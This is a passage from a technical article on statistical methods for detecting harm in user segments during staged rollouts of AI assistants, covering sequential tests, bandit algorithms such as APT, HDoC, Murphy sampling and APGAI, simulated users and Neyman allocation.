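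Often the best approach is to have reviewers read the sessions the classifier flags. In the example, they would read 244 sessions instead of 10,000 and find 45 of the 50 harmful ones. They would also need to check a random sample of unflagged sessions from every segment to learn what the classifier misses.

### Why repeated checks cause errors

Results arrive every day in a rollout, and it would be irresponsible to ignore them until the end. But a standard test designed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate has that rate only if the company checks the results once. The probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent with five evenly spaced checks, 19 percent with ten, and about 37 percent with a hundred.

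Checking the results repeatedly makes errors more likely, and the type of error depends on which result prompts the company to act. Halting the rollout the first time a segment looks harmful leads to too many false alarms, while widening access the first time a segment looks safe leads to too many false all-clears, which are worse for users.

A *sequential test* allows for this by keeping a running score. In the earlier example, with a 2 percent segment limit and a suspected harm rate of 5 percent, the score starts at 1. Each harmful session multiplies it by 2.5, the ratio calculated there, and each harmless session multiplies it by 0.969. If the true rate is 2 percent or less, the score doesn't rise on average. In that case, Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives as a basis for continuous monitoring, guarantees that the score has at most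 a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check after every session and declare the segment harmful if the score reaches 20. Six harmful sessions out of 120 give a score of only about 7, but ten out of 200 give about 26, which is enough. A company watching ten segments at once would use a threshold of 200 instead of 20 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

The same reasoning produces an *always-valid confidence interval*, a range that has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at every look simultaneously. For the difference between a new system and a control group, one common version is

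d ± √[ V(V + c)/c × (2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + c)/V)) ],

where d is the observed difference, V is its variance, α is the permitted error and c is a constant that the tester sets according to the size of difference expected. Even with the best choice of c, this interval is about 55 percent wider than an ordinary one at 95 percent. To make it equally narrow, the company would need about 2.4 times as many sessions.

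If the rollout has a deadline, an always-valid method is more conservative than necessary, because it reserves some of its permitted error for checks that will never happen. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative designed at Meta, a *group sequential* test, which has a fixed schedule of checks. It checks results daily from day five, for at most 17 days, and stops when the final result is predictable enough. On about 2,000 past experiments, it took 8 days on average, against 14 for the usual fixed-length test, and the estimated error rates stayed consistent with their targets. The targets included a false-positive rate of 10 percent, and the metric was a business one, so a company testing for harm might want stricter settings and would save less time.

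The guarantee also depends on people following the test's stopping rule. Perini and colleagues warn that staff often wait for more data after they should have stopped. Continuing after a signal to abandon a feature gives it extra chances to pass by luck, so the error rate is no longer controlled. In a rollout, waiting to see whether an alarm goes away would have the same effect.

### Uber's staged rollouts

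Uber ran a system of this kind years before companies were releasing AI agents. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber released changes to its app. Typically, 1 percent of users received a change on the first day, then 5, 20, 50 and finally 100 percent. Until the last stage, a control group of the same size kept the old version. Equal sizes mattered because the stages fell on different days. If most of the users with the new feature had joined on a busy Saturday and most of the control group on a quiet Tuesday, differences between the days would have distorted the comparison. A sequential test compared logins, orders and crashes in the two groups and alerted the developers if the new version was doing worse.

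Uber learned that a sequential test isn't enough by itself. According to Feng and Zhao, two of its data scientists, the false-positive rate under continuous monitoring was about 50 percent with an ordinary test and just over 30 percent with a basic sequential test. The basic sequential test treated every session as independent, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. Uber fixed this by dividing users at random into groups, ten in its published tests, and recalculating each metric with one group left out at a time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the metric is, because all of a person's sessions stay in the same group. The false-positive rate fell to 5 percent. An AI company has the same problem if it counts five harmful sessions from one user as five independent observations.

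A rollout also needs a rule for how quickly to expand when nothing has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues compared a fixed schedule with two adaptive rules. The *power-based* rule gives the feature to as many users as the test needs to detect a set amount of damage. The *risk-based* rule expands as fast as it can while keeping the probability of excessive total damage below a limit:

P(users with the feature × damage per user > C) ≤ R.

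They ran each rule 200 times on fault-free real data and 200 times with an artificial deterioration averaging 5 percent. They set R at 10 percent.

| Rule | False alarms | Faults detected | Hours to detect a fault | Hours to full release if no fault | Faulty releases with damage above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower fixed schedule | 1% | 97% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Faster fixed schedule | 1% | 99% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
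| Power-based | 1.5% | 99% | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 1% | 99% | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based rule was fastest in both situations and allowed excessive damage no more often than the slow schedule. It suits a rollout that might harm people, because C could be a number of harmful sessions, set separately for each segment.

The framework tests all the target users together, so a fault affecting a small segment can go unnoticed. Uber did catch a fault in phone-number login while the feature was live in a single city, but that was because the city was the whole rollout. The framework also relied on frequent events that the app recorded automatically, and rare harms are harder to measure. Even for a metric with an average of about 0.8, Uber estimated that it needed around 18,000 users to be 90 percent confident that a change had not made things worse by more than 3 percent.

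AI companies now have similar tools. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, a platform for running experiments and switching features on and off for chosen users (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*). Statsig already offered sequential tests. Whether such tests protect small segments depends on which groups and harms a company uses them to monitor.

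### Harm that takes weeks to appear

A one-day stage can reveal a broken login, but some harms from AI build up slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study that followed people over time, measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. A reviewer reading one session would be unlikely to spot changes in any of these.

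When a rollout is growing, harm that takes time to appear looks rarer than it is. Suppose an assistant eventually makes 4 percent of its users emotionally dependent, and this takes three weeks to show. The company adds 1,000 users in the first week, 2,000 in the second, 4,000 in the third and 8,000 in the fourth. After four weeks, only the first 1,000 have used the assistant for at least three weeks, and 40 of them show dependence. The company therefore measures a rate of 0.27 percent across all 15,000 users.

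Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, note that analysts routinely count an event they haven't yet seen as a zero. This is less misleading when a control group joined at the same times, since both groups' data are equally incomplete. But a new system that delays harm without preventing it will still look safer for a while. Lindon and Kallus offer always-valid intervals for the difference between the groups up to any given date, without assuming that the difference will last. To learn about the eventual harm, the company has to wait. It could calculate the harm rate only among people who have used the system for at least three weeks, and leave at least that long between stages.

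### When nobody knows which segment to test

The methods described so far require the company to have thought of the right segment. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) presents CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously), a method for experiments in which the company hasn't thought of that segment.

In simulations, a standard test for harm did badly when a treatment harmed only a minority. Each simulated experiment had 2,000 participants, half of whom received the treatment, which had no effect on anyone outside the minority. The test, which is common in clinical trials, checked the overall results halfway through. When the minority was 10 percent of participants, the test stopped fewer than 20 percent of the experiments, even though the harm was large, at one standard deviation. This was because the harm averaged over everyone was only a tenth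 of a standard deviation, or about 1.6 times the standard error (the margin of random error) at the halfway point. Among the minority alone, it would have been about five times the standard error, even with a tenth of the data.

CLASH tries to recover that stronger signal in two steps.

1. It estimates how much the treatment harms each participant, given characteristics such as age or type of device. It can use any suitable machine-learning method, and it leaves out each participant's own result when making that participant's estimate, so that one person's bad luck doesn't look like a pattern. It then converts the estimate into a weight, roughly the probability that the treatment harms this person: w = 1 − Φ((m − e)/s). Here e is the estimated harm, s is its standard error, m is the smallest harm that matters, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
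2. It runs an ordinary stopping test in which each participant counts in proportion to that weight.

When m = 0.1, a participant with an estimated harm of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98. One with an estimated harm of zero and the same standard error gets 0.31, which falls to 0.02 once more data has cut the standard error to 0.05. With enough data, the test depends almost entirely on data from the people the treatment harms. If it harms nobody, all the weights shrink towards zero and the test rarely stops the experiment.

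In simulations with 4,000 participants, a 12.5 percent minority and three checks, CLASH stopped harmful trials significantly more often than the standard test. For large harms, it did as well as a test that used advance knowledge of who belonged to the minority. When the treatment was harmless, it stopped trials no more often than the standard test.

Adam and colleagues also tried CLASH on a software update that a technology company had tested on 500,000 users in eight regions, about half of whom received the update. A measure of bad user experience rose sharply in one region and slightly in three, stayed about the same in two and fell in two. The researchers checked the results every 20,000 users. CLASH stopped the experiment after 40,000 users, as did an ideal test that looked only at the worst region. The aggregate test needed 60,000, and SUBTLE, an earlier method for finding harm in unknown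 groups, needed 80,000. When the researchers shuffled the order of users 1,000 times, CLASH stopped at the same check as the ideal test in 63 percent of the shuffles.

The result is encouraging, though this was a fairly easy case. The update affected a measure available for every user, and the company had recorded the regions, so it could have tested all eight separately. CLASH is more useful when a company has recorded ten characteristics and doesn't know which combination matters. It still can't find a group unless at least one of those characteristics helps to identify it.

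It also needs plenty of data. In simulations with 200 participants, it could miss harm because each check included only 10 to 20 people from the affected group. It performed poorly with around 500 characteristics, and Adam and colleagues advise shortening the list first. Its guarantees hold only for large samples. Rare harms would probably be even harder to detect, since most sessions in the affected group would still be harmless.

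When CLASH signals harm, people still have to decide whether to stop the rollout for everyone, stop it only for the affected group, or continue if the harm is minor and the benefit large. To find the group, they can look at what participants with weights near 1 have in common. It would be sensible to confirm the finding on new sessions before making that group a fixed segment in the next stage.

### Harm hidden inside a segment

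Even in a perfectly chosen segment, the harm rate is an average over different people. Suppose retired people have a harm rate of 5 percent with both the old assistant and the new one. The new assistant may be harming the same people who would have come to harm with the old one, or it may be protecting all of them and harming an equal number of others.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of people who would have been fine under the old system but do badly under the new one the *fraction negatively affected*. Nobody can measure it directly, because each person experiences only one of the two systems at a time. An experiment can only set bounds. If p₀ is the old harm rate and p₁ the new one,

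max(p₁ − p₀, 0) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

For the retired people, the fraction who are worse off is between 0 and 5 percent, and more data of the same kind won't narrow that range. The range can be very wide when outcomes are more common. If half of all people do badly under each system, anywhere from 0 to 50 percent of all people could be worse off.

Dividing people into segments can narrow the bounds. If harm rises from 1 to 3 percent in one half of the users and falls from 3 to 1 percent in the other, the overall rate doesn't change. But the new system must have harmed at least 2 percent of the first half, which is 1 percent of everyone. Kallus found something similar in data on French job-seekers. Moving them from privately run to publicly run counselling slightly raised their average chance of finding work within six months. But including their characteristics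 in the analysis showed that the move must have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found jobs.

It couldn't show which people those were. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) likewise concludes that subgroup averages don't adequately reveal individual risk and can sometimes mislead. This is one reason to keep an absolute limit even when a company is only replacing an old system. The fraction negatively affected can't exceed the new harm rate, so in a segment with a harm rate below 2 percent, fewer than 2 percent of people can be newly harmed. A comparison with the old system doesn't guarantee this.

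That holds if each person counts once. The harm rate per session can be very different from the share of people affected. In the ChatGPT study, about a fifth of health conversations were high-risk, but 52 to 62 percent of the users who had health conversations had at least one that was high-risk. Harmful sessions can also be concentrated among a few people. Fifteen harmful sessions among retired people might mean one bad purchase each for fifteen people, or five wrong orders each for three people. The company should count both sessions and people.

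## Finding a harmful segment quickly

Once a company has defined its segments and can judge sessions, it has to choose which segment to review next. *Bad arm existence checking*, a method from Tabata and colleagues, matches this task most closely. It stops as soon as one segment proves harmful.

### Checking whether a harmful segment exists

The company sets two limits. In the running example, the lower limit is the segment limit of 2 percent, and the upper limit is a harm rate the company must not miss, say 5 percent. The company then proceeds as follows.

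1. Pick a segment that is still under suspicion and review one of its sessions. At the start, every segment is under suspicion.
2. If there is now enough evidence that the segment's harm rate is above the lower limit, stop and raise the alarm.
3. If there is enough evidence that its harm rate is below the upper limit, drop the segment and review no more of it.
4. Otherwise go back to step 1. If no segments remain, give the all-clear.

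If any segment is at 5 percent or more, the company should raise the alarm, and if all are below 2 percent, it should give the all-clear. If the worst segment is in the grey zone between these limits, either answer is acceptable. Without a grey zone, a segment at exactly 2 percent could keep the test running indefinitely. However, the grey zone weakens the all-clear, which shows only that no segment has reached 5 percent.

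The company can decide both step 2 and step 3 using the running score from the sequential test described earlier, which rises with each harmful session and falls slightly with each harmless one. With ten segments and a 5 percent chance of error, the company raises the alarm when a segment's score reaches 200 and drops the segment when its score falls to 0.05.

Raising the alarm takes stronger evidence than dropping a segment, because the ten segments share a 5 percent allowance for false alarms but each has its own 5 percent allowance for a false all-clear. The dropped segments are therefore not a reliable list of safe ones. If three segments are harmful, the chance of wrongly dropping at least one could be about 14 percent. A company that wants to publish a list of safe segments should wait until the score of each segment on it falls to one in 200.

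Clearing a segment with a 1 percent harm rate takes about 140 sessions, and setting off the alarm for one at 5 percent takes about 325. Segments near 3.3 percent take the longest, around 600 sessions, because their score drifts neither up nor down. Clearing ten segments at 1 percent takes roughly 1,400 sessions, while showing that all ten are below 2 percent takes at least 8,500.

Tabata and colleagues use confidence intervals instead of this score. For a segment with observed harm rate r after n sessions, the interval runs from

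r − √[ln(KN/δ) / 2n] to r + √[ln(N/δ) / 2n],

where K is the number of segments, δ is the permitted error and N is a constant that depends mainly on the width of the grey zone. The extra K in the lower end is the same division of the error among segments. These intervals are valid for any outcome between 0 and 1, so they take no advantage of the fact that harm is rare. In the example they would need about 8,900 sessions, not 325, to identify a segment at 5 percent.

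The same problem appears in one of their simulations, which took the real ad click rates of 20 user categories and multiplied them by 100, giving rates between 1 and 6.2 percent. With limits just above and below 6.6 percent, the test took about 151,000 draws to clear all 20 categories, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 10,000. A company should keep the procedure but replace the intervals.

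### Choosing the next segment to review

The choice in step 1 matters mainly when some segment is harmful. If none is, the company has to drop every segment anyway.

APT (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding), from Locatelli and colleagues, sorts every segment into harmful or safe. The company computes √n × |r − limit| for each segment and reviews the one with the smallest value, which favours segments that are near the limit or have few reviews. This makes sense for a complete list, because borderline segments need the most evidence, but it wastes sessions when finding one obviously harmful segment would be enough.

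Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017), in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, propose a rule called HDoC for a task in between. The company announces each harmful segment as soon as it has confirmed it, then looks for the next. It always reviews the segment with the highest value of

r + √(ln t / 2n),

where t is the total number of sessions so far. The second term is an allowance for uncertainty, which keeps the company from ignoring a segment after a lucky start. HDoC would suit a company that wants to withdraw the system from one harmful segment after another.

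HDoC wastes sessions when several segments are about equally harmful. Each review of one segment reduces its allowance, so another moves to the top, and the company gathers evidence on all of them when evidence on one would be enough. HDoC also works poorly when harm is rare. After 400 sessions, 100 from each of four segments, the allowance is 17 percentage points, far more than any likely difference between the segments, so the company would end up reviewing them almost in rotation. Kano and colleagues expect that a version with tighter bounds, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, would do better.

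For existence checking, Tabata and colleagues remove the absolute value from APT and have the company review the segment with the *largest* √n × (r − limit). Once a segment looks harmful, the company keeps reviewing it until either raising the alarm or finding that the early results were misleading.

Suppose the company has reviewed 100 sessions from each of four segments. Both rules use 3.5 percent, halfway between the two limits. With four segments, the alarm goes off at a score of 80.

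| Segment | Harmful sessions | Score | APT (smallest next) | Existence-checking variant (largest next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 0 of 100 | 0.04 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Office workers | 2 of 100 | 0.30 | 15 | −15 |
| Students | 3 of 100 | 0.77 | 5 | −5 |
| Retired people | 6 of 100 | 13 | 25 | +25 |

The rules disagree immediately. If the company reviews sessions in batches of 100, it might continue like this:

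| Batch | APT | Existence-checking variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students: 5 of 200 harmful | Retired people: 11 of 200 harmful, score 67 |
| 2 | Students: 7 of 300 harmful | Retired people: 16 of 300 harmful, score 341, alarm |
| 3 | Office workers: 4 of 200 harmful | |

After three batches under APT, the company knows more about students and office workers but hasn't tested retired people again, whereas under the variant it has already stopped the rollout.

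In simulations with 100 arms, limits of 10 and 30 percent and a permitted error of 1 percent, the variant needed about 920 draws when one arm was above the line and 50 when 25 arms were. An upper-confidence rule like HDoC's needed about 2,430 and 280 in those two cases. But the variant can keep sampling a segment barely above the line instead of a much worse one that would be easier to confirm.

*Murphy sampling*, from Kaufmann and colleagues, takes its name from Murphy's law and proceeds as though a harmful segment must exist. They describe it for the lowest of several means, so for harm the company applies it in reverse:

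1. For each segment, keep a probability distribution over its possible harm rates, and update it after every review.
2. Draw one harm rate at random from each distribution.
3. If none of the drawn rates is above the limit, discard them all and draw again.
4. Review a session from the segment with the highest drawn rate.

Without step 3, this is *Thompson sampling*, a much older method. It works well when a harmful segment exists, because the company soon devotes nearly all its reviews to the worst one. It does badly when no segment is harmful. Suppose one segment is at 1.5 percent, three are at 0.5 percent and the limit is 2 percent. The most efficient way to clear all four is to devote about 80 percent of reviews to the first and 7 percent to each of the others. Under Thompson sampling, the first segment's share would approach 100 percent, so clearing the other three would take a very long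 time.

Step 3 corrects this by keeping only the draws in which some segment is harmful, so when every segment looks safe, reviews go to those where harm is still plausible. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that each segment's share of reviews converges to the most efficient share whether or not a harmful segment exists. In their simulation with five safe arms, Murphy sampling did about as well as a confidence-bound rule that is optimal for that case, while Thompson sampling "fails dramatically". Discarding draws takes more computing as the evidence of safety grows, but in their experiments the test ended before this became impractical.

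Murphy sampling is probably the best default for a company that doesn't know whether it will find harm. The variant of APT is simpler and is a good choice when harm is likely.

The company can also stop sooner by combining evidence from several suspicious segments. Suppose three of ten segments each have 7 harmful sessions out of 80. Each has a score of 63, well below the single-segment threshold of 200, but the product of their scores is about 250,000. The threshold for this product has to account for the many groups of three the company could have picked. Under a weighting that Kaufmann and colleagues recommend, that threshold is 24,000, so the company can raise the alarm, although it can't yet say which of the three segments is harmful. The weighting also raises the threshold for a single segment from 200 to 2,000, so pooling is worthwhile only if the company expects harm in several segments.

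### When the review budget runs out

These procedures continue until they reach an answer, but a company may have to decide by a set date. *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (Jourdan and Réda, 2023) presents APGAI, a method that can give an answer at any time. The company doesn't have to set the number of reviews or the permitted error in advance. If every observed harm rate is at or below the limit, the current answer is that no segment is harmful, and the company next reviews the segment with the weakest evidence of safety. If any rate is above the limit, the current answer is the segment with the strongest evidence of harm, and the company reviews that segment again. APGAI chooses segments the same way as the existence-checking variant of APT.

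When no segment is harmful, the proven bound on the probability of error after t sessions shrinks roughly like

exp(−t / 18H), where H = Σ 1/(hᵢ − τ)².

For even sampling, the corresponding bound shrinks like exp(−t × g² / 2K), where g is the smallest distance between any segment's harm rate and the limit. With ten segments, APGAI's bound is better only if one segment is close to the limit and the other nine are so far from it that they add almost nothing to H. APGAI looks better in the simulations. In one, based on 18 ways of giving stem cells to premature babies with brain damage, APGAI and other adaptive methods found an effective treatment more reliably than even sampling did with up to 200 measurements. But when the good arms differed widely, APGAI occasionally took an extremely long time to confirm one. Having it sample every arm from time to time solved the problem.

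Jourdan and Réda discuss the "unverifiable" number of samples, after which a method's answer is very likely to be right but can't yet be certified. A company whose budget runs out at that point should report each segment as harmful, cleared or undecided.

If the budget in the example had run out after the first extra batch from retired people, the company could have reported that it had ruled out a harm rate of 5 percent for software developers but had reached no decision on office workers, students or retired people. The score of 67 for retired people would have justified an alarm if the permitted error had been 6 percent instead of 5. Before testing, the company should decide what happens to undecided segments. The cautious choice is not to widen their access.

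### Counting misclassified segments

A company with dozens of segments may accept a few wrong labels. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that minimises the expected number of misclassified arms under a fixed budget, whereas APT minimises the probability of making any mistake.

The difference matters when a segment lies almost exactly on the limit. Any method will mislabel it about half the time, so the probability of at least one mistake stays near 50 percent however well the company does elsewhere. Under APT, that segment could also absorb much of the budget. LSA, the algorithm of Tao and colleagues, instead selects the segment with the smallest value of

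α × n × (r − limit)² + ½ ln n,

where α is a constant that the tester sets. The second term grows with every review, so a borderline segment eventually loses its turn to others that the company can still label correctly. Tao and colleagues show that even sampling can need a budget larger by a factor proportional to the number of arms to do as well as the best method.

The expected number of misclassified segments has little to do with average harm, even though it is an average. It counts a mistake about software developers, with 60 percent of sessions, the same as a mistake about retired people, with 3 percent. It also doesn't distinguish between missing a segment at 2.5 percent and missing one at 50 percent, or between missing harm and raising a false alarm. LSA would be a reasonable way to choose which of 60 small segments to study more closely, but a poor basis for deciding whether to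 release.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The segment that looks worst after a search often looks bad partly by chance. Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, deal with this by separating the search from the confirmation. In their method, SEE, the company first searches with a permitted error of one in three. When it finds a segment that seems harmful, it reviews new sessions from that segment alone, at the strict standard it needs. If confirmation takes too long, the company goes back to searching with a permitted error of one in nine, then one in 27, and so on. With an overall error limit of 5 percent, it can't accept an all-clear before the fourth search.

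SEE's guarantee still holds when one segment is exactly at the limit and another is above it, whereas the known guarantees for HDoC and APGAI do not. Because SEE separates search from confirmation, a company could search with a cheap automatic classifier and save its human reviewers for confirmation.

PSEEB, a 2026 method from Li and Cheung, is for cases where many segments are harmful. The company puts the segments in random order and forms nested groups from the first one, two, four, eight and so on, up to all of them. It alternates among separate tests, one for each group, and stops when any test confirms a harmful segment. It can conclude that no segment is harmful only from the test that covers every segment. If 50 of 200 segments are harmful, a random group of eight has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one, and searching eight takes much less testing than searching 200. With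 only ten segments, the company would have to run five tests that share no sessions, so it would probably do better with a simpler method.

Other recent work is closer to how companies operate. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) studies sampling in batches, as in a rollout whose results arrive in stages. *Multi-thresholding Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) handles several thresholds at once, which might suit a company with separate limits for lost money and leaked messages. For identifying the worst segment, *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* gives a general way to convert a method that runs until it reaches a set confidence level into one that stays within a fixed number of samples.

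### How many people the search harms

Every session in these tests involves a real user, and finding a harmful segment means that some of its members have already come to harm. With ten segments and the thresholds above, the alarm needs at least six harmful sessions, however dangerous the system is. The averages are higher:

| Harm rate of the segment | Reviewed sessions before the alarm | Harmful sessions among them |
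|---|---|---|
| 5% | 325 | 16 |
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 20% | 36 | 7 |

These figures assume that the company starts with the harmful segment. If one segment has a harm rate of 5 percent and the other nine have a rate of 1 percent, a company that tests them one at a time in random order will drop four or five safe segments on average before it reaches the harmful one. The search then takes about 950 sessions, of which about 23 are harmful. If the company instead reviews all ten in rotation and drops the safe ones along the way, it needs about 1,600 sessions, of which 29 are harmful.

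The actual harm can be much greater, because these totals include only reviewed sessions. Suppose reviewers read one in 20 of retired people's sessions. By the time they have read 325 and found 16 harmful ones, retired people have had 6,500 sessions, 325 of them harmful. In an early stage, the company should therefore admit only about as many users as its reviewers can keep up with. Otherwise, choosing sessions cleverly will save reviewers time but won't protect many users.

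It also matters whether the company is choosing which sessions to read or whom to invite. If retired people already have access, reading more of their sessions exposes nobody to more harm. If the company invites more retired people because they seem to be at risk, it deliberately concentrates the harm on them. Tabata and colleagues describe each draw as a loss suffered, but they minimise the number of draws rather than the total loss. None of the rules above weighs the harm to the people in the sample against the value of a faster answer.

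Sixteen wrong orders may be acceptable as a way to find the fault if the company can refund them. For harm as serious as emptied bank accounts, sixteen cases would be unacceptable, so the company needs evidence from somewhere other than real users.

### Testing with simulated users and replayed conversations

Old conversations are one source of such evidence. The company gives the new version messages that people sent to the previous one and has reviewers judge its responses. If the assistant sends email and buys things, the company also needs a mock mailbox and a mock shop, so that mistakes have no real consequences.

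Replay works best for the first response, because later messages from the recorded user may answer something the new assistant never said. If the old assistant ordered a kettle immediately and the new one asks which kettle, the recording contains no reply. Replay also covers only the people who used the old version and the things they could do with it. A segment that hardly used it will have few recorded conversations, and a new feature such as payments will have none.

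Simulated users avoid both problems. The company has a language model play a retired person with a particular goal, without scripting the conversation. It can run thousands of these sessions for a segment that would take months to produce as many real ones. But the simulated person may not behave like a real one. A language model may write clearer requests than many people do, notice a wrong address before confirming an order, or give up less easily. Running more sessions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for these differences. If the harm begins with a confused message that the simulated user never sends, the measured harm rate will be zero after 100 sessions or 100,000.

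Simulation can still reduce harm to real users. The company can fix the faults it finds before users encounter them, and it can begin the real test with the segments that did worst in simulation. In the ten-segment example, starting with the right segment would cut the expected number of harmful sessions from 23 to 16. Under Murphy sampling, the company could also use simulated results to help set the starting distributions in step 1, as long as it keeps those distributions broad enough for data from real sessions to outweigh them quickly.

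A harmful result in simulation is a good reason to delay a release, since the company can inspect the conversation and judge whether a real person might have had it. A clean result is much weaker evidence and shouldn't count towards dropping a segment. The company can check its simulations against reality in segments that already have access, but a close match for software developers wouldn't show that its simulations of retired people are realistic.

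## Showing that average harm is low and choosing whom to release to

A company searching for a harmful segment soon concentrates its reviews on the people who seem to be in trouble. To measure average harm, it has to spread its reviews more widely, because large segments make up most of the average even when they are fairly safe.

### Measuring average harm for a fixed set of users

Once the company has decided who will get the assistant, the simplest way to estimate average harm is to pick sessions at random from all users and report the fraction that reviewers judge harmful. If average harm is 0.6 percent, as in the first example, an estimate from 1,000 sessions has a standard error of 0.244 percentage points.

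*Stratified sampling* does slightly better. The company decides how many sessions to review from each segment, instead of leaving that to chance, and weights the results by share. If it reviews nᵢ sessions from segment i and finds that a fraction rᵢ are harmful, its estimate of average harm is

Σ sᵢrᵢ,

and the variance of that estimate is

Σ sᵢ²σᵢ² ÷ nᵢ, where σᵢ² = hᵢ(1 − hᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of a single session's outcome. Because the formula squares the shares, uncertainty about a small segment adds little to the uncertainty in the average, so a company can measure average harm precisely while knowing almost nothing about 3 percent of its users.

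*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, reviews each segment in proportion to sᵢσᵢ, its share times the standard deviation of its outcomes. This gives the lowest possible variance for a given number of sessions. Compared with reviewing in proportion to share alone, it gives more reviews to segments whose outcomes vary more, which are the segments with higher harm rates when harm is a rare yes-or-no outcome.

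The table divides 1,000 reviews among the four segments from the first example. The last column shows how they might be divided after a search that settled on retired people.

| Segment | Share | Harm rate | σ (points) | Proportional | Neyman | Search for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 60% | 0.4% | 6.3 | 600 | 525 | 50 |
| Office workers | 25% | 0.6% | 7.7 | 250 | 267 | 50 |
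| Students | 12% | 0.5% | 7.1 | 120 | 117 | 50 |
| Retired people | 3% | 5.0% | 21.8 | 30 | 91 | 850 |
| Standard error of the average (points) | | | | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.613 |

Neyman allocation triples the reviews for retired people, but more than half still go to developers. After the search, the standard error is as large as the average harm the company is trying to measure.

Neyman allocation modestly reduces the number of sessions the company needs, from about 3,200 under proportional sampling to 2,800. Either design gives a 90 percent chance of showing that average harm is below 1 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error and a single check at the end. The difference would be larger if reviewers graded harm on a scale and one segment's scores varied far more than the others'.

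Neyman allocation also depends on standard deviations that the company doesn't know yet. The company can estimate them from a small pilot, but 30 sessions from retired people have a 21 percent chance of containing no harm. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign retired people no further reviews. The company can guard against this by giving every segment at least its proportional number of reviews.

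The shares in the formula should be those of the next stage, since that is the stage the company is deciding about. If retired people will make up 20 percent of sessions in that stage but supplied only 30 of the 1,000 reviews, the standard error is 0.8 points, too large for the estimate to be much use. Neyman allocation with the new shares would assign them about 446 reviews and reduce the standard error to 0.3 points.

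The company should estimate average harm from a separate random sample. Reweighting the results of a search for harm is imprecise, and it can bias the estimate because reviewers tend to abandon segments that look safe by luck. Suppose they read 20 sessions from a segment with a harm rate of 5 percent, then move on if they find no harm and read 180 more if they do. About 36 percent of the time, they will move on and record a harm rate of zero. Over many repetitions, the recorded rate averages 3.4 percent. Curth and colleagues give the same warning about treatment effects in adaptive trials.

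### Comparing several versions of a system

A company may have several new versions of its assistant and want to know which, if any, are less harmful than the current one. *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations* (Russac, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of problem. A/B/n testing means trying several versions of something at once.

The arms here are versions of the product, not segments. At each step, a user arrives from one of several known subpopulations, and the company chooses which version that user gets. It judges each version by the weighted sum of its average results in the subpopulations. Russac and colleagues proposed a method for choosing which version to give each user, so as to find the versions better than the current one (the control) as quickly as possible, and tested it on synthetic data and data from a real experiment. For harm, a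 better version is one with a lower weighted harm rate.

Weighting both versions' segment harm rates by the same shares prevents a difference in users from looking like a difference between versions. If retired people account for 3 percent of the control's sessions and 6 percent of a new version's, the raw harm rate will be 0.6 percent for the control and 0.74 percent for the new version, even if both have the same harm rate in every segment.

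The weights are also fixed in advance, so a company can't improve a version's result by leaving out the people it serves worst. In a staged rollout, the company can often leave people out.

### Two ways to choose the release set

Curth and colleagues propose two algorithms for choosing which patients should get a drug. The algorithms can be restated for harm by replacing the drug's effect on a group with a segment's safety margin, which is the harm limit minus the segment's harm rate. If the company is comparing a new version with an old one, the margin is the old version's harm rate minus the new version's. The company then reviews one session from each version at every step, as the drug trial enrols patients in pairs.

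Both algorithms need a review budget, two permitted error rates, and a *minimum margin*, which is the smallest margin the company wants to be reasonably sure of detecting. The permitted error rate for wrongly releasing the system is strict, such as 5 percent, and the rate for wrongly dropping a segment is looser, such as 10 percent.

**AdaGGI** (adaptive good subgroup identification) clears segments one at a time, so the limit is the segment limit.

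1. Review a few sessions from every segment.
2. Choose a segment that is still undecided and review another session from it.
3. Clear the segment if the whole confidence interval for its margin is above zero. With ten segments, each interval has a permitted error of 0.5 percent, so that the total stays within 5 percent.
4. Drop the segment if the whole interval is below the minimum margin, using the looser permitted error.
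5. Repeat from step 2 until every segment is cleared or dropped, or the budget runs out. The release set consists of the cleared segments.

Curth and colleagues try three rules for step 2. The optimistic rule chooses the segment whose margin has the highest *upper* confidence bound, as HDoC does in the search for harm. The cautious rule chooses the segment with the highest *lower* bound, the one closest to being cleared. Because the cautious rule can keep choosing a segment that looked safe only early on, a mixed rule selects both segments for review when the two choices differ.

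**AdaGCPI** (adaptive good composite subpopulation identification) tests the segments together, so the limit is the average limit.

1. Put every segment in the candidate release set.
2. Review one session from each segment in the set. If their shares are unequal, draw sessions in proportion to share.
3. Pool these sessions with the earlier ones from the same segments. If the whole interval for the average margin is above zero, release to the entire set and stop.
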